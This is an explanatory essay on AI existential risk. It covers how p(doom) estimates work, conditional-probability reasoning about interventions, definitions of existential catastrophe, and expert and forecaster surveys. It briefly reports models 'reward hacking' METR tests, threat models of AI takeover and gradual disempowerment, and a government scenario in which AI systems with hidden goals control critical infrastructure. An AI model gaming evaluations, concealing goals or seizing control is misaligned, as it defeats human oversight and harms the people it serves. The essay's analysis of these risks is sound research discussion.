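# Strategies for shifting the probabilities of good and bad outcomes from advanced AI

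## What does it mean to shift the odds of good and bad outcomes from AI?

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence expect it to surpass humans, but they disagree about how that will turn out. Some think it will probably end in an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. Others expect great benefit, or some mixture. They usually express these views as probabilities, and most think people can still change the probabilities. An intervention is any action taken to change the chance or the quality of an outcome, such as a research programme, a company's safety rule, a law or a treaty.

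### AI in December 2026

The strongest AI systems now work as agents that use tools, carry out many steps without help and finish some software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this with a model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) later introduced longer and more open-ended tasks, and models do worse on those that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's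 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI also does a growing share of AI research. Alignment, making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, remains imperfect. METR's reviewers still have to search test runs for "reward hacks", where a model gets the score without doing the task as intended.

AI's share of AI research matters because it could create a feedback loop. A model that speeds up research helps its developers build a better model sooner, and the better model speeds up research further. If AI automated the whole process, progress might become very rapid, which is called an intelligence explosion. This could quickly lead to superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task.

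The most direct evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. Both estimates are uncertain. The factor of two ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace METR's reasoning.

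These models still look some way from fully automating AI research. METR (2026) thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than earlier models at tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to automate AI research completely. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that benchmark results carry over to real work. Naam compares an extrapolated time horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026 with figures OpenAI and Google have published for tasks inside their own companies. The extrapolation is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which would mean that models reliably finish tasks of only about ten minutes at those companies. The 26.7 hours is itself reconstructed from other test scores, so the extrapolation may account for some of the gap. Even so, a doubled pace on well-defined tasks is weaker evidence about the pace of research as a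 whole than it sounds.

The possibility of an intelligence explosion is mostly a timing problem for anyone planning an intervention. People might have only months between a clear warning and the outcome, but negotiating a treaty or building a new field of research takes years.

### Probability without a track record

The probabilities in this debate are subjective. Each one measures how strongly a particular person believes something, given what that person knows. An insurer can price fire insurance by counting how many houses burned in past years, but there is no such record for superintelligence because nobody has built it. If it destroyed a society, no one there would be left to record the outcome.

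"P(doom)" is an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* compares such beliefs with a bet on sport. A spectator may think team A has a 20% chance of winning, and so be willing to bet at 4 to 1 odds against it, even though the two teams have never met. The spectator considers these odds fair because someone who stakes £1 on team A would expect to win £4 one time in five and lose £1 the other four times, breaking even on average.

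Such numbers are hard to check. The explainer acknowledges that people's figures change with what they happen to be thinking about, even when they have learned nothing new. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer and Nobel laureate, has given such estimates himself, but he told CNN that people who do so are "just giving you their gut feeling", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

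Putting numbers on these risks still has some value. "I'm optimistic" can mean a risk below 1% to one speaker and below 20% to another, yet the two would seem to agree if they used only words. Numerical estimates also have to be consistent with each other. A person who puts the chance of extinction from AI within ten years at 10% cannot put the chance within fifty years at 5%, since the longer period includes the shorter one. Consistency doesn't make a belief correct, but it helps people break the belief into parts and find which part they dispute.

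### How an intervention changes the total

The tool for taking it apart is conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true. Someone might think catastrophe 10% likely if companies develop AI carefully and 30% likely if they race each other. To get from these to an overall figure, the person lists scenarios that do not overlap and that between them cover every possibility, and then adds up:

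P(catastrophe) = sum over all scenarios of P(scenario) × P(catastrophe given that scenario)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance of a race to build advanced AI and a 40% chance of careful development, and that the risk of a bad outcome is 30% in a race and 10% with careful development. The total risk is then 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10%, or 22%. A treaty that makes a race less likely would reduce the 60%, while alignment research that makes a race less dangerous would reduce the 30%.

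| | Chance of a race | Risk in a race | Chance of careful development | Risk under careful development | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60% | 30% | 40% | 10% | 22% |
| Treaty | 40% | 30% | 60% | 10% | 18% |
| Research | 60% | 20% | 40% | 10% | 16% |
| Treaty and research | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% | 14% |

The treaty moves 20 percentage points of probability from the dangerous scenario to the safer one, without changing the risk within either. Its benefit is the probability moved times the gap in risk between the scenarios, which is 0.2 × 20 points, or 4 points. If careful development were just as dangerous as a race, the gap would be zero and the treaty would have no benefit, however much it slowed the race. So two people can agree about a treaty's chances of slowing the race and still disagree about whether it is worth having.

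The research lowers the risk in a race by 10 points without changing how likely each scenario is. Since the chance of a race is 0.6, the research lowers the overall risk by 0.6 × 10, or 6 points. Together, the two interventions lower the overall risk by 8 points, rather than the 10 you would get by adding their separate effects, because the research only helps in a race and the treaty makes a race less likely.

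One intervention can also affect both parts of the sum. If the research reassures companies so much that the chance of a race rises from 60% to 80%, the total becomes 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10%, or 18%, and a third of the benefit is lost. Much of the argument over particular proposals is about side effects like this one.

A p(doom) figure given alone doesn't show which time period or conditions it assumes. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, points out that the term can refer to the probability that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, soon after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board), or after the arrival of superintelligence. Even one person's estimates of these can differ widely. Someone who thinks superintelligence is 50% likely this century, and catastrophe is 40% likely if it arrives,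 could honestly give their p(doom) as either 40% or 20% (ignoring any risk from weaker AI).

A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that people usually give their p(doom) without saying what they assume anyone will do about the risk. Listeners can then mistake it for a fixed quantity like the Planck constant, when it might be much lower under effective global regulation than if nobody acts. The single figure is an average over the speaker's guesses about how people will respond, but a planner needs a separate probability for each response.

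Improving the futures that avoid catastrophe is a separate aim from making catastrophe less likely. Lowering the risk from 22% to 14% doesn't improve the futures in which no catastrophe would have happened anyway, and these could differ enormously in how good they are. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a disappointing one in which people are safe and comfortable, but AI does everything better than they do and they no longer see the point of their lives. The paper lists this under "ikigai risks", after a Japanese word for a purpose in life.

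The same arithmetic can compare the two aims if we are willing to score outcomes on a single scale. Suppose a catastrophe scores 0, the best achievable future scores 100, and futures without a catastrophe average 50. With a 22% risk of catastrophe, the expected score is 0.78 × 50, or 39. The research in the table cuts the risk to 16%, which raises the score to 0.84 × 50, or 42. Keeping the risk at 22% but raising the average for futures without a catastrophe from 50 to 54 also gives about 42. This calculation leaves out whether anyone knows how to achieve either improvement, and what it would take.

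### Where the bad outcomes come from

Grey and Segerie sort the risks by cause because an intervention has to fit the source of the danger. A measure that stops a terrorist may do little against misaligned AI, which pursues goals that conflict with what people intended. At worst, the result is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes.

Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, for instance to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. AI adds to the danger because it might let one person do what used to take a team of experts.

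People in a government, an army or a company could also use AI to seize power. AI surveillance might then help them build a regime that nobody can remove.

Humans can gradually lose influence even if no AI system malfunctions and nobody plots anything. This happens if people and institutions keep handing work and decisions to AI, each time for a sensible reason, until humans have little say in how the world runs.

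Grey and Segerie classify both the concentration of power and the gradual loss of influence as "systemic" risks, which they define as threats that no single actor intended. This definition fits gradual loss well but fits a planned seizure of power poorly, because someone intends the seizure and the defences against it have more in common with defences against misuse.

The sources also overlap. An attacker might corrupt a model's training, causing misalignment, and competition between companies can make all of these dangers worse by making the companies rush. Someone who estimates a risk for each source and adds the four results will therefore count some catastrophes twice, unless they assign each mixed case to a single source.

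### How "p(doom)" reached the public

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to use the term p(doom), in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Tyler, a sceptic, was asking why people had so consistently overestimated it. For over a decade, mainly LessWrong's readers and AI researchers used the term. Journalists began using it in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists in the field, began to warn the public about AI. By December of that year, Business Insider India's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) was describing it as a morbid question going round the technology industry.

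The debate over whether AI could cause human extinction reached a far larger audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed Coxon. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. His estimate made headlines at large outlets, including CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

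Some readers took Hubinger's post for a blunder and others for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Axios explained it more charitably, saying that researchers and the public interpret such a number differently. Researchers in a laboratory can use 10% to express great uncertainty about something unprecedented, but passengers who heard that number from an aircraft maker's head of safety before take-off would want to get off the plane.

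The conditions attached to Hubinger's 10% figure also changed as reporters passed it on. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, noted that Hubinger considered current risks low, and presented the 10% as the chance without proper safeguards, which would make it a conditional probability. Axios reported the estimate without that condition. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the company's board that same week, made an explicitly conditional prediction that people will permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment. Axios also placed Hubinger's figure for extinction next to a figure from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for things going "really, really badly".

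## Are the possible outcomes of two kinds, or do they form a range?

Two people who give the same p(doom) may be worried about different things. Hubinger's 10% was for human extinction, while Amodei's phrase, things going "really, really badly", could also cover a world in which everyone survives under a permanent dictatorship. A single probability of catastrophe describes the future well if the possible outcomes fall into two groups, one far worse than the other, but it leaves out a lot if there are many outcomes in between.

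### Definitions of existential catastrophe

The simplest definition of existential catastrophe counts only extinction. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) tests this definition with a story about a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Under this definition the catastrophe is the eruption, even though most of the damage happened when the regime took power, because after that people could only wait for something to kill them all.

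Even extinction is hard to define. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will inevitably die out at some point, so only an early extinction can be a catastrophe. Humans evolving into another species would not be a disaster in itself either. Greaves therefore settles on the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. People who care about humans in particular will not accept this definition, because if sentient AI replaced humans and lived good lives, that would not count as extinction.

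The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential risk, defined it more broadly, to include both premature extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable future development. Under this definition, the catastrophe occurs when the regime takes over.

Bostrom's definition is hard to apply to a takeover if people have a slight chance of escaping the regime. If we say the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out something we have the same reasons to prevent. But if we say it is one, and people later escape, the destruction wasn't permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that "potential isn't binary", since the regime reduces humanity's potential without eliminating it. Defining potential as the best future still possible doesn't solve the problem. Greaves notes that if people have a 1% chance of overthrowing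 the regime, the best possible future is as good as it ever was, so by this definition the takeover wouldn't reduce potential at all.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a free future is worth 100 and a future under the regime is worth 0. If freedom seemed certain before the takeover and has a 1% chance afterwards, expected value falls from 100 to 1. If the regime then closes the last escape route, expected value falls from 1 to 0. The takeover and the closing of the escape route are separate existential catastrophes because each destroys a large fraction of the remaining expected value.

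Greaves makes this more precise. An event is an existential catastrophe if

expected value without the event − expected value with it > α × (expected value without the event − expected value if humanity died out at once)

The part in brackets is the value of humanity's future, and α is the threshold for a "large fraction". Greaves thinks 90% is a sensible choice for α but that 50% would also be reasonable. An event that reduces this value by 70% is therefore a catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90%. The definition sorts events into two kinds by setting a threshold on a continuous scale.

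Greaves also considers defining an existential catastrophe by the value actually lost, rather than by the loss of expected value. Nobody could then be sure that a dictatorship's takeover was an existential catastrophe, even after it happened, because the dictatorship might still fall. Helping someone across the road could count as one if a chain of accidents led from it to a dictatorship a century later.

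Expected value is also a difficult measure to use because bad news can lower it without making the future any worse. Suppose AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows this and everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. If people discover the truth, their estimate of the future's value falls sharply, though the discovery hasn't changed that future. Similarly, a discouraging experiment in alignment research can raise everyone's p(doom) without making anyone less safe. Ordinary conditional probability doesn't distinguish revealing a bad future from causing one, because a permanent dictatorship is more likely given that people find evidence of it. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which considers what would happen if an event occurred and holds fixed everything the event wouldn't affect.

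None of these expected-value definitions requires the harm to last. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and then dies, after which life returns to normal. The torture could destroy as much value as extinction. Greaves suggests we might add a permanence condition to exclude such cases, since the realistic worries are all about lasting losses.

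### Existential eucatastrophes

The opposite of an existential catastrophe is an existential eucatastrophe, an event that greatly raises expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord took the word "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who coined it for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They call the chance of an existential eucatastrophe an existential hope. Overthrowing the regime against 99 to 1 odds would be an existential eucatastrophe, since it would raise expected value from 1 to 100. The origin of life may have been another.

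Greaves shows how the two concepts are related using a simple model with two possible states of the world, one much better than the other, and both better than extinction. Say the good state is worth 100, the bad state 10 and extinction 0.

If the two states are equally likely, the expected value is 55. Reaching the good state would raise it by 45 points and reaching the bad one would lower it by 45, a change of 82% in either case. With a threshold of 50%, the good state is a eucatastrophe and the bad one is a catastrophe. Anything that makes the good state more likely therefore both lowers existential risk and raises existential hope.

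If the good state is 95% likely, the expected value is 95.5. Reaching the good state would then add only 4.5 points, so it is no longer a eucatastrophe, but reaching the bad state would subtract 85.5 points and is still a catastrophe. Two people can therefore agree about what the two states are like and still describe them differently, because an optimist measures them against an expected good future and a pessimist against an expected bad one.

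### Why outcomes might fall into two clusters

The model simply assumes two states. One reason to expect something like this from AI is that people will either keep the ability to correct AI systems or lose it. They can fix even bad mistakes if they keep it, but if they lose it to systems with the wrong goals, those goals will shape everything that follows. Paul Christiano, the former head of alignment at OpenAI, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that if people failed at alignment as badly as possible, they would lose close to 100% of humanity's potential. He didn't say the full 100% because the result would probably be a little better than a barren Earth.

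Power also tends to reinforce itself. A government that controls AI surveillance can find its opponents early. This makes the government harder to remove, so it has time to build more surveillance. Small differences at the start could then grow into very large ones.

An outcome in the middle would also have to last, and over long periods even a modest risk of lock-in becomes a near certainty. Lock-in is a state of affairs that becomes practically impossible to reverse. If a world with partial human control has a 5% chance of some kind of lock-in every decade, its chance of avoiding lock-in for a thousand years is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%.

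Lock-in makes an outcome permanent, though, without determining how good it is. Grey and Segerie discuss value lock-in, which would freeze today's moral and political views before people have had time to improve them. Such a world might always be comfortable for most people but quite unjust to some. The argument from lock-in shows that the future will probably reach some permanent state, but there could be many such states.

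### Gradual disempowerment and the outcomes in between

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how a gradual loss of human influence could become permanent. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. In America, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it.

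AI could gradually remove this dependence. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that lets faster AI systems make decisions. People who expect AI to take over a job have less reason to train for it, which makes AI still more attractive to employers. As wages shrink, consumers have less influence over what the economy produces, and strikes and boycotts become less effective. A government that is funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Voters could ask the government to step in, but companies that profit from AI can spend some of that money to influence politicians and public opinion.

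Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live well on investments, government payments or a basic income but have almost no say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of potential, but the difference between the two would matter a great deal to the people living through them.

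The gap between relative and absolute disempowerment is better evidence for a range of outcomes than the slow pace is, because a slow process can still have only two end points. The feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe would tend to push a society that has lost some influence towards losing nearly all of it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. If a war or a shortage of computer chips interrupted it, people might lose part of their influence and keep the rest for a long time. The feedback loops seem to rule out this kind of intermediate outcome.

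Some very bad outcomes also count as "good" under this division. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for harm that affects roughly 10% of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and "existential" for harm that permanently prevents recovery. By these definitions, a war that killed a billion people would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild.

Extinction may not be the worst outcome either. Grey and Segerie also describe "s-risks", which a scale ending at extinction would leave out. These are futures with far more suffering than all of history so far, for example because people create trillions of sentient digital minds and make them work in terrible conditions.

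### Christiano's several answers

Christiano's 2023 estimates show how much a person's p(doom) depends on what counts as doom. In the table, "powerful AI" means AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build; 7% by later systems that AI builds |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
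| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% mass death without a takeover; 15% other causes, such as a permanent dystopia |

His answer could have been 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on the question. Most people survive in about half of the takeovers he had in mind. They also survive in more than half of all the ruined futures, or 26 of the 46 percentage points, made up of 11 for takeover without mass death and 15 for other ruined futures that most people survive. He thought survival would depend mainly on whether the AI systems cared at least a little about humans.

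These figures allow for the efforts that Christiano expected people to make to avoid a takeover. If nobody made any, he thought the chance that human-built systems would take over was about 50%, rather than 15%. He warned that the numbers were very rough, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next. Such large swings make it hard to compare his estimates with other people's, but they don't explain the gap between his own 20% and 46%, because the 46% includes the 20%.

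### What researchers and forecasters expect

Surveys can test how many experts think in terms of two clusters by asking them to assign probabilities to a range of outcomes. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. They asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% between five long-run outcomes for humanity. A LessWrong summary, *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, gives the results.

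| Long-run effect on humanity | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (people flourish far more than before) | 10% | 23% |
| Good on balance | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad on balance | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (for instance, humans die out) | 5% | 9% |

Someone who believed in two clusters would put nearly all the probability in the top and bottom rows. These researchers put only 32% there on average. They are also unlikely to be split into two camps, one expecting a very good outcome and the other extinction, because half of them gave at least 25% to the second row alone.

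The researchers were also less divided into optimists and pessimists than you might expect from the public debate. Most (64%) gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

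Grace and colleagues also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". They split respondents into groups and gave each group a different version of the question:

| Cause and period | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

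Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the median for loss of control was twice as high. Each person saw only one version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the wording clearly affected the answers. It also seems odd that the mean for all extremely bad outcomes in the five-way question was just 9%.

These questions combine extinction and disempowerment, so nobody can tell from the answers how many respondents expected people to survive. A respondent who pictured a rich world in which humans have no influence might have counted it as disempowerment here and as good on balance in the five-way question.

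Several researchers criticised the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions came from a "doomer" perspective. He objected in particular to questions that told respondents to assume machines would come to outperform humans at everything. The five-way question did include that assumption, but the extinction questions did not. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Van Erven's objection is more serious for anyone using the survey to learn how the possible outcomes are distributed, since respondents may have imagined quite different events.

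Critics also questioned who had answered the survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that Grace and colleagues had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risk very seriously. Grace replied that there should be at least one survey of whether AI researchers are worried about existential risk. Only 15% of those contacted responded. Grace and colleagues had kept the invitations vague so as not to attract people with strong views. They also checked for signs of bias among the respondents and found none large enough to change the results much.

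A more recent survey separates the size of AI's effect from whether the effect is good. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers Wave 8 of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran in April and May 2026. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. Panellists estimated where AI would stand in 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

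On average, experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 24% and level 10 11%, which leaves 30% for level 7 or below. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers. Both groups therefore thought AI's effect by 2040 would probably be no greater than electricity's, though both had raised their estimates since the previous summer. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, but METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Forecasters who underestimate the speed of progress may also underestimate how extreme its effects will be, so both groups' estimates may still be too low.

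Many experts expect AI to have both good and bad effects, and a future like that is hard to place on a line from doom to utopia. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected it to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. On narrower questions, 72.7% of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, and 68.4% thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. If the same experts answered both questions, at least 41% of them must have expected both. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers the institute's Wave 10, gives a similar picture. If progress is rapid, the panel forecasts ten more years of life expectancy but not much more happiness.

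### Scoring futures on six scales

British officials have given up the single line. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures and scores each from 1 to 5 on six scales:

- how capable AI is
- how widely companies, countries and the public share access to it
- how secure and controllable it is
- how much people use it
- how far it replaces workers
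- how well countries cooperate

The Slow Burn scenario scores 1 for capability, 3 for access, 4 for security, 1 for use, 1 for replacing workers and 3 for cooperation. AI progress slows down, defences against cyberattacks mostly keep up, and the economy gains little. Open Frontier has the same capability score, but scores 5 for access and 2 for security. Many companies and countries compete, prices are low, and criminals can get powerful models too.

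Two of the other scenarios share a higher level of capability, at which AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, humans stay involved in most tasks and the economy creates many new jobs. In Transformation Economy, AI systems are generally safe but replace a large share of office workers, and most of the profits go abroad. A British minister could not work out which of these to prepare for from a forecast of AI's abilities or of whether it escapes human control.

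Take-Off is closest to what people have in mind when they give a p(doom). In this future, AI outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task and compresses decades of science into years. But the systems have hidden goals and control much of the critical infrastructure, so there are both enormous benefits and a serious danger of takeover.

These scenarios are weak evidence that possible outcomes form a range, because the officials chose them to contrast with each other and gave no probabilities. They also stop at 2030, apart from short notes on the following decade, and leave out anything the British government might do in response. For an earlier edition, the office combined the extremes of five scales into 32 possible futures and kept 13, discarding the rest as implausible or incoherent. That result favours the view that outcomes cluster, since the scales are not independent and some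 combinations of good and bad don't make sense.

### When two categories are enough

Dividing outcomes into catastrophe and everything else is a fair approximation when outcomes differ much less within each category than between the two, and when an intervention works by moving probability from one category to the other. Preventing a takeover by badly misaligned AI probably meets both conditions. If Christiano is right that such a takeover would destroy nearly all of humanity's potential, exactly what the AI would do with its power matters little to the calculation. Alignment research that lowered the chance of takeover from 22% to 15% would be worth roughly 7% of the difference in value between the two categories.

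The approximation fails for interventions that improve outcomes within a category. Suppose developers could not prevent takeovers but could halve Christiano's 11% chance of mass death through takeover by making AI systems care slightly more about humans. The chance of takeover would still be 22%, so someone who tracked only that number would see no benefit, even though the chance of mass death would fall by 5.5 percentage points. The approximation also misses most of the benefit of policies that share out AI's profits, since they mainly affect futures in which no catastrophe happens.

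The threshold can also distort priorities. Suppose a future could be worth 100, and any loss of more than 90% counts as a catastrophe. An intervention that raises the value of an outcome from 9 to 11 then counts as preventing a catastrophe, while one that raises it from 11 to 60 does not, even though it gains almost 25 times as much. Planners can avoid most of these mistakes by giving separate probabilities for mass death, takeover and other lasting losses, as Christiano did, and by saying roughly how bad they think each would be.

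## How likely do forecasters and researchers think a catastrophe is?

Published estimates of the risk from AI range from less than one in a million to 99.99%. They differ partly because people have estimated the chances of different outcomes (mass death, extinction, takeover and disempowerment) over periods from one year to a thousand. But people also disagree widely when they answer the same question, and months of organised argument have done little to reduce their disagreement.

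### Forecasts from experts and superforecasters

The newest large set of forecasts comes from Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave separate answers for two scenarios. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered:

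| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Combining these estimates into one figure also requires a probability for each scenario. Someone who held the median views, thought the two scenarios equally likely and ruled out anything in between would put the risk by 2100 at 6%. The medians also look more precise than they are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

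A catastrophe in this sense need not be existential, because the survivors might recover, and a takeover in which hardly anyone died would not count as a catastrophe.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous, because it leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the harm would ever reach the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into requiring safeguards first.

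Both groups think smaller disasters likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The public's figure was 35%. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Superforecasters therefore see serious risks from AI, even though they have usually given lower estimates of extinction than experts. They seem to doubt that an accident or attack would grow large enough to threaten everyone.

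The median expert on the panel put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI, compared with about 30% of the total risk if progress is slow. The median expert also saw a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid progress, at least two of eight large democracies, including the United States, Britain and India, will become authoritarian by 2040.

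All these forecasts account for what the panellists expect governments to do. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

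A second survey from 2026 found much more pessimistic estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, which collects expert judgements over several rounds. It asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. According to the summary *Prioritizing risks from AI*, the experts gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. Much of the difference from Wave 9 comes from this study's lower threshold for catastrophe. An outcome could qualify if it killed a million people, about 0.01% of humanity, or caused $100 billion in losses.

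The threshold doesn't fully explain the difference between the estimates. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely. Wave 9's experts considered an even lower threshold, 50 deaths or $100 billion, and thought that if such an event happened by 2050, there was a one in four chance it would happen by 2031. Their medians imply only about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. The 18 risks overlap, which would lower the 85% a good deal. The Delphi study's estimates are probably also higher because each expert rated only the risks in their own speciality, and people tend to specialise in dangers they take seriously. When all the experts chose their three biggest worries from the full list, no risk won a majority. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%.

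### Estimates from people who work on existential risk

In February 2026, people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in work on existential risk and AI safety, answered a survey question: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine respondents agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Half were between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

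The respondents didn't all mean the same thing by disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another didn't count futures in which people deliberately hand power to a successor species that keeps many human values.

The median respondent thought there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI that can do more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation between expected year and risk was weak (−0.25).

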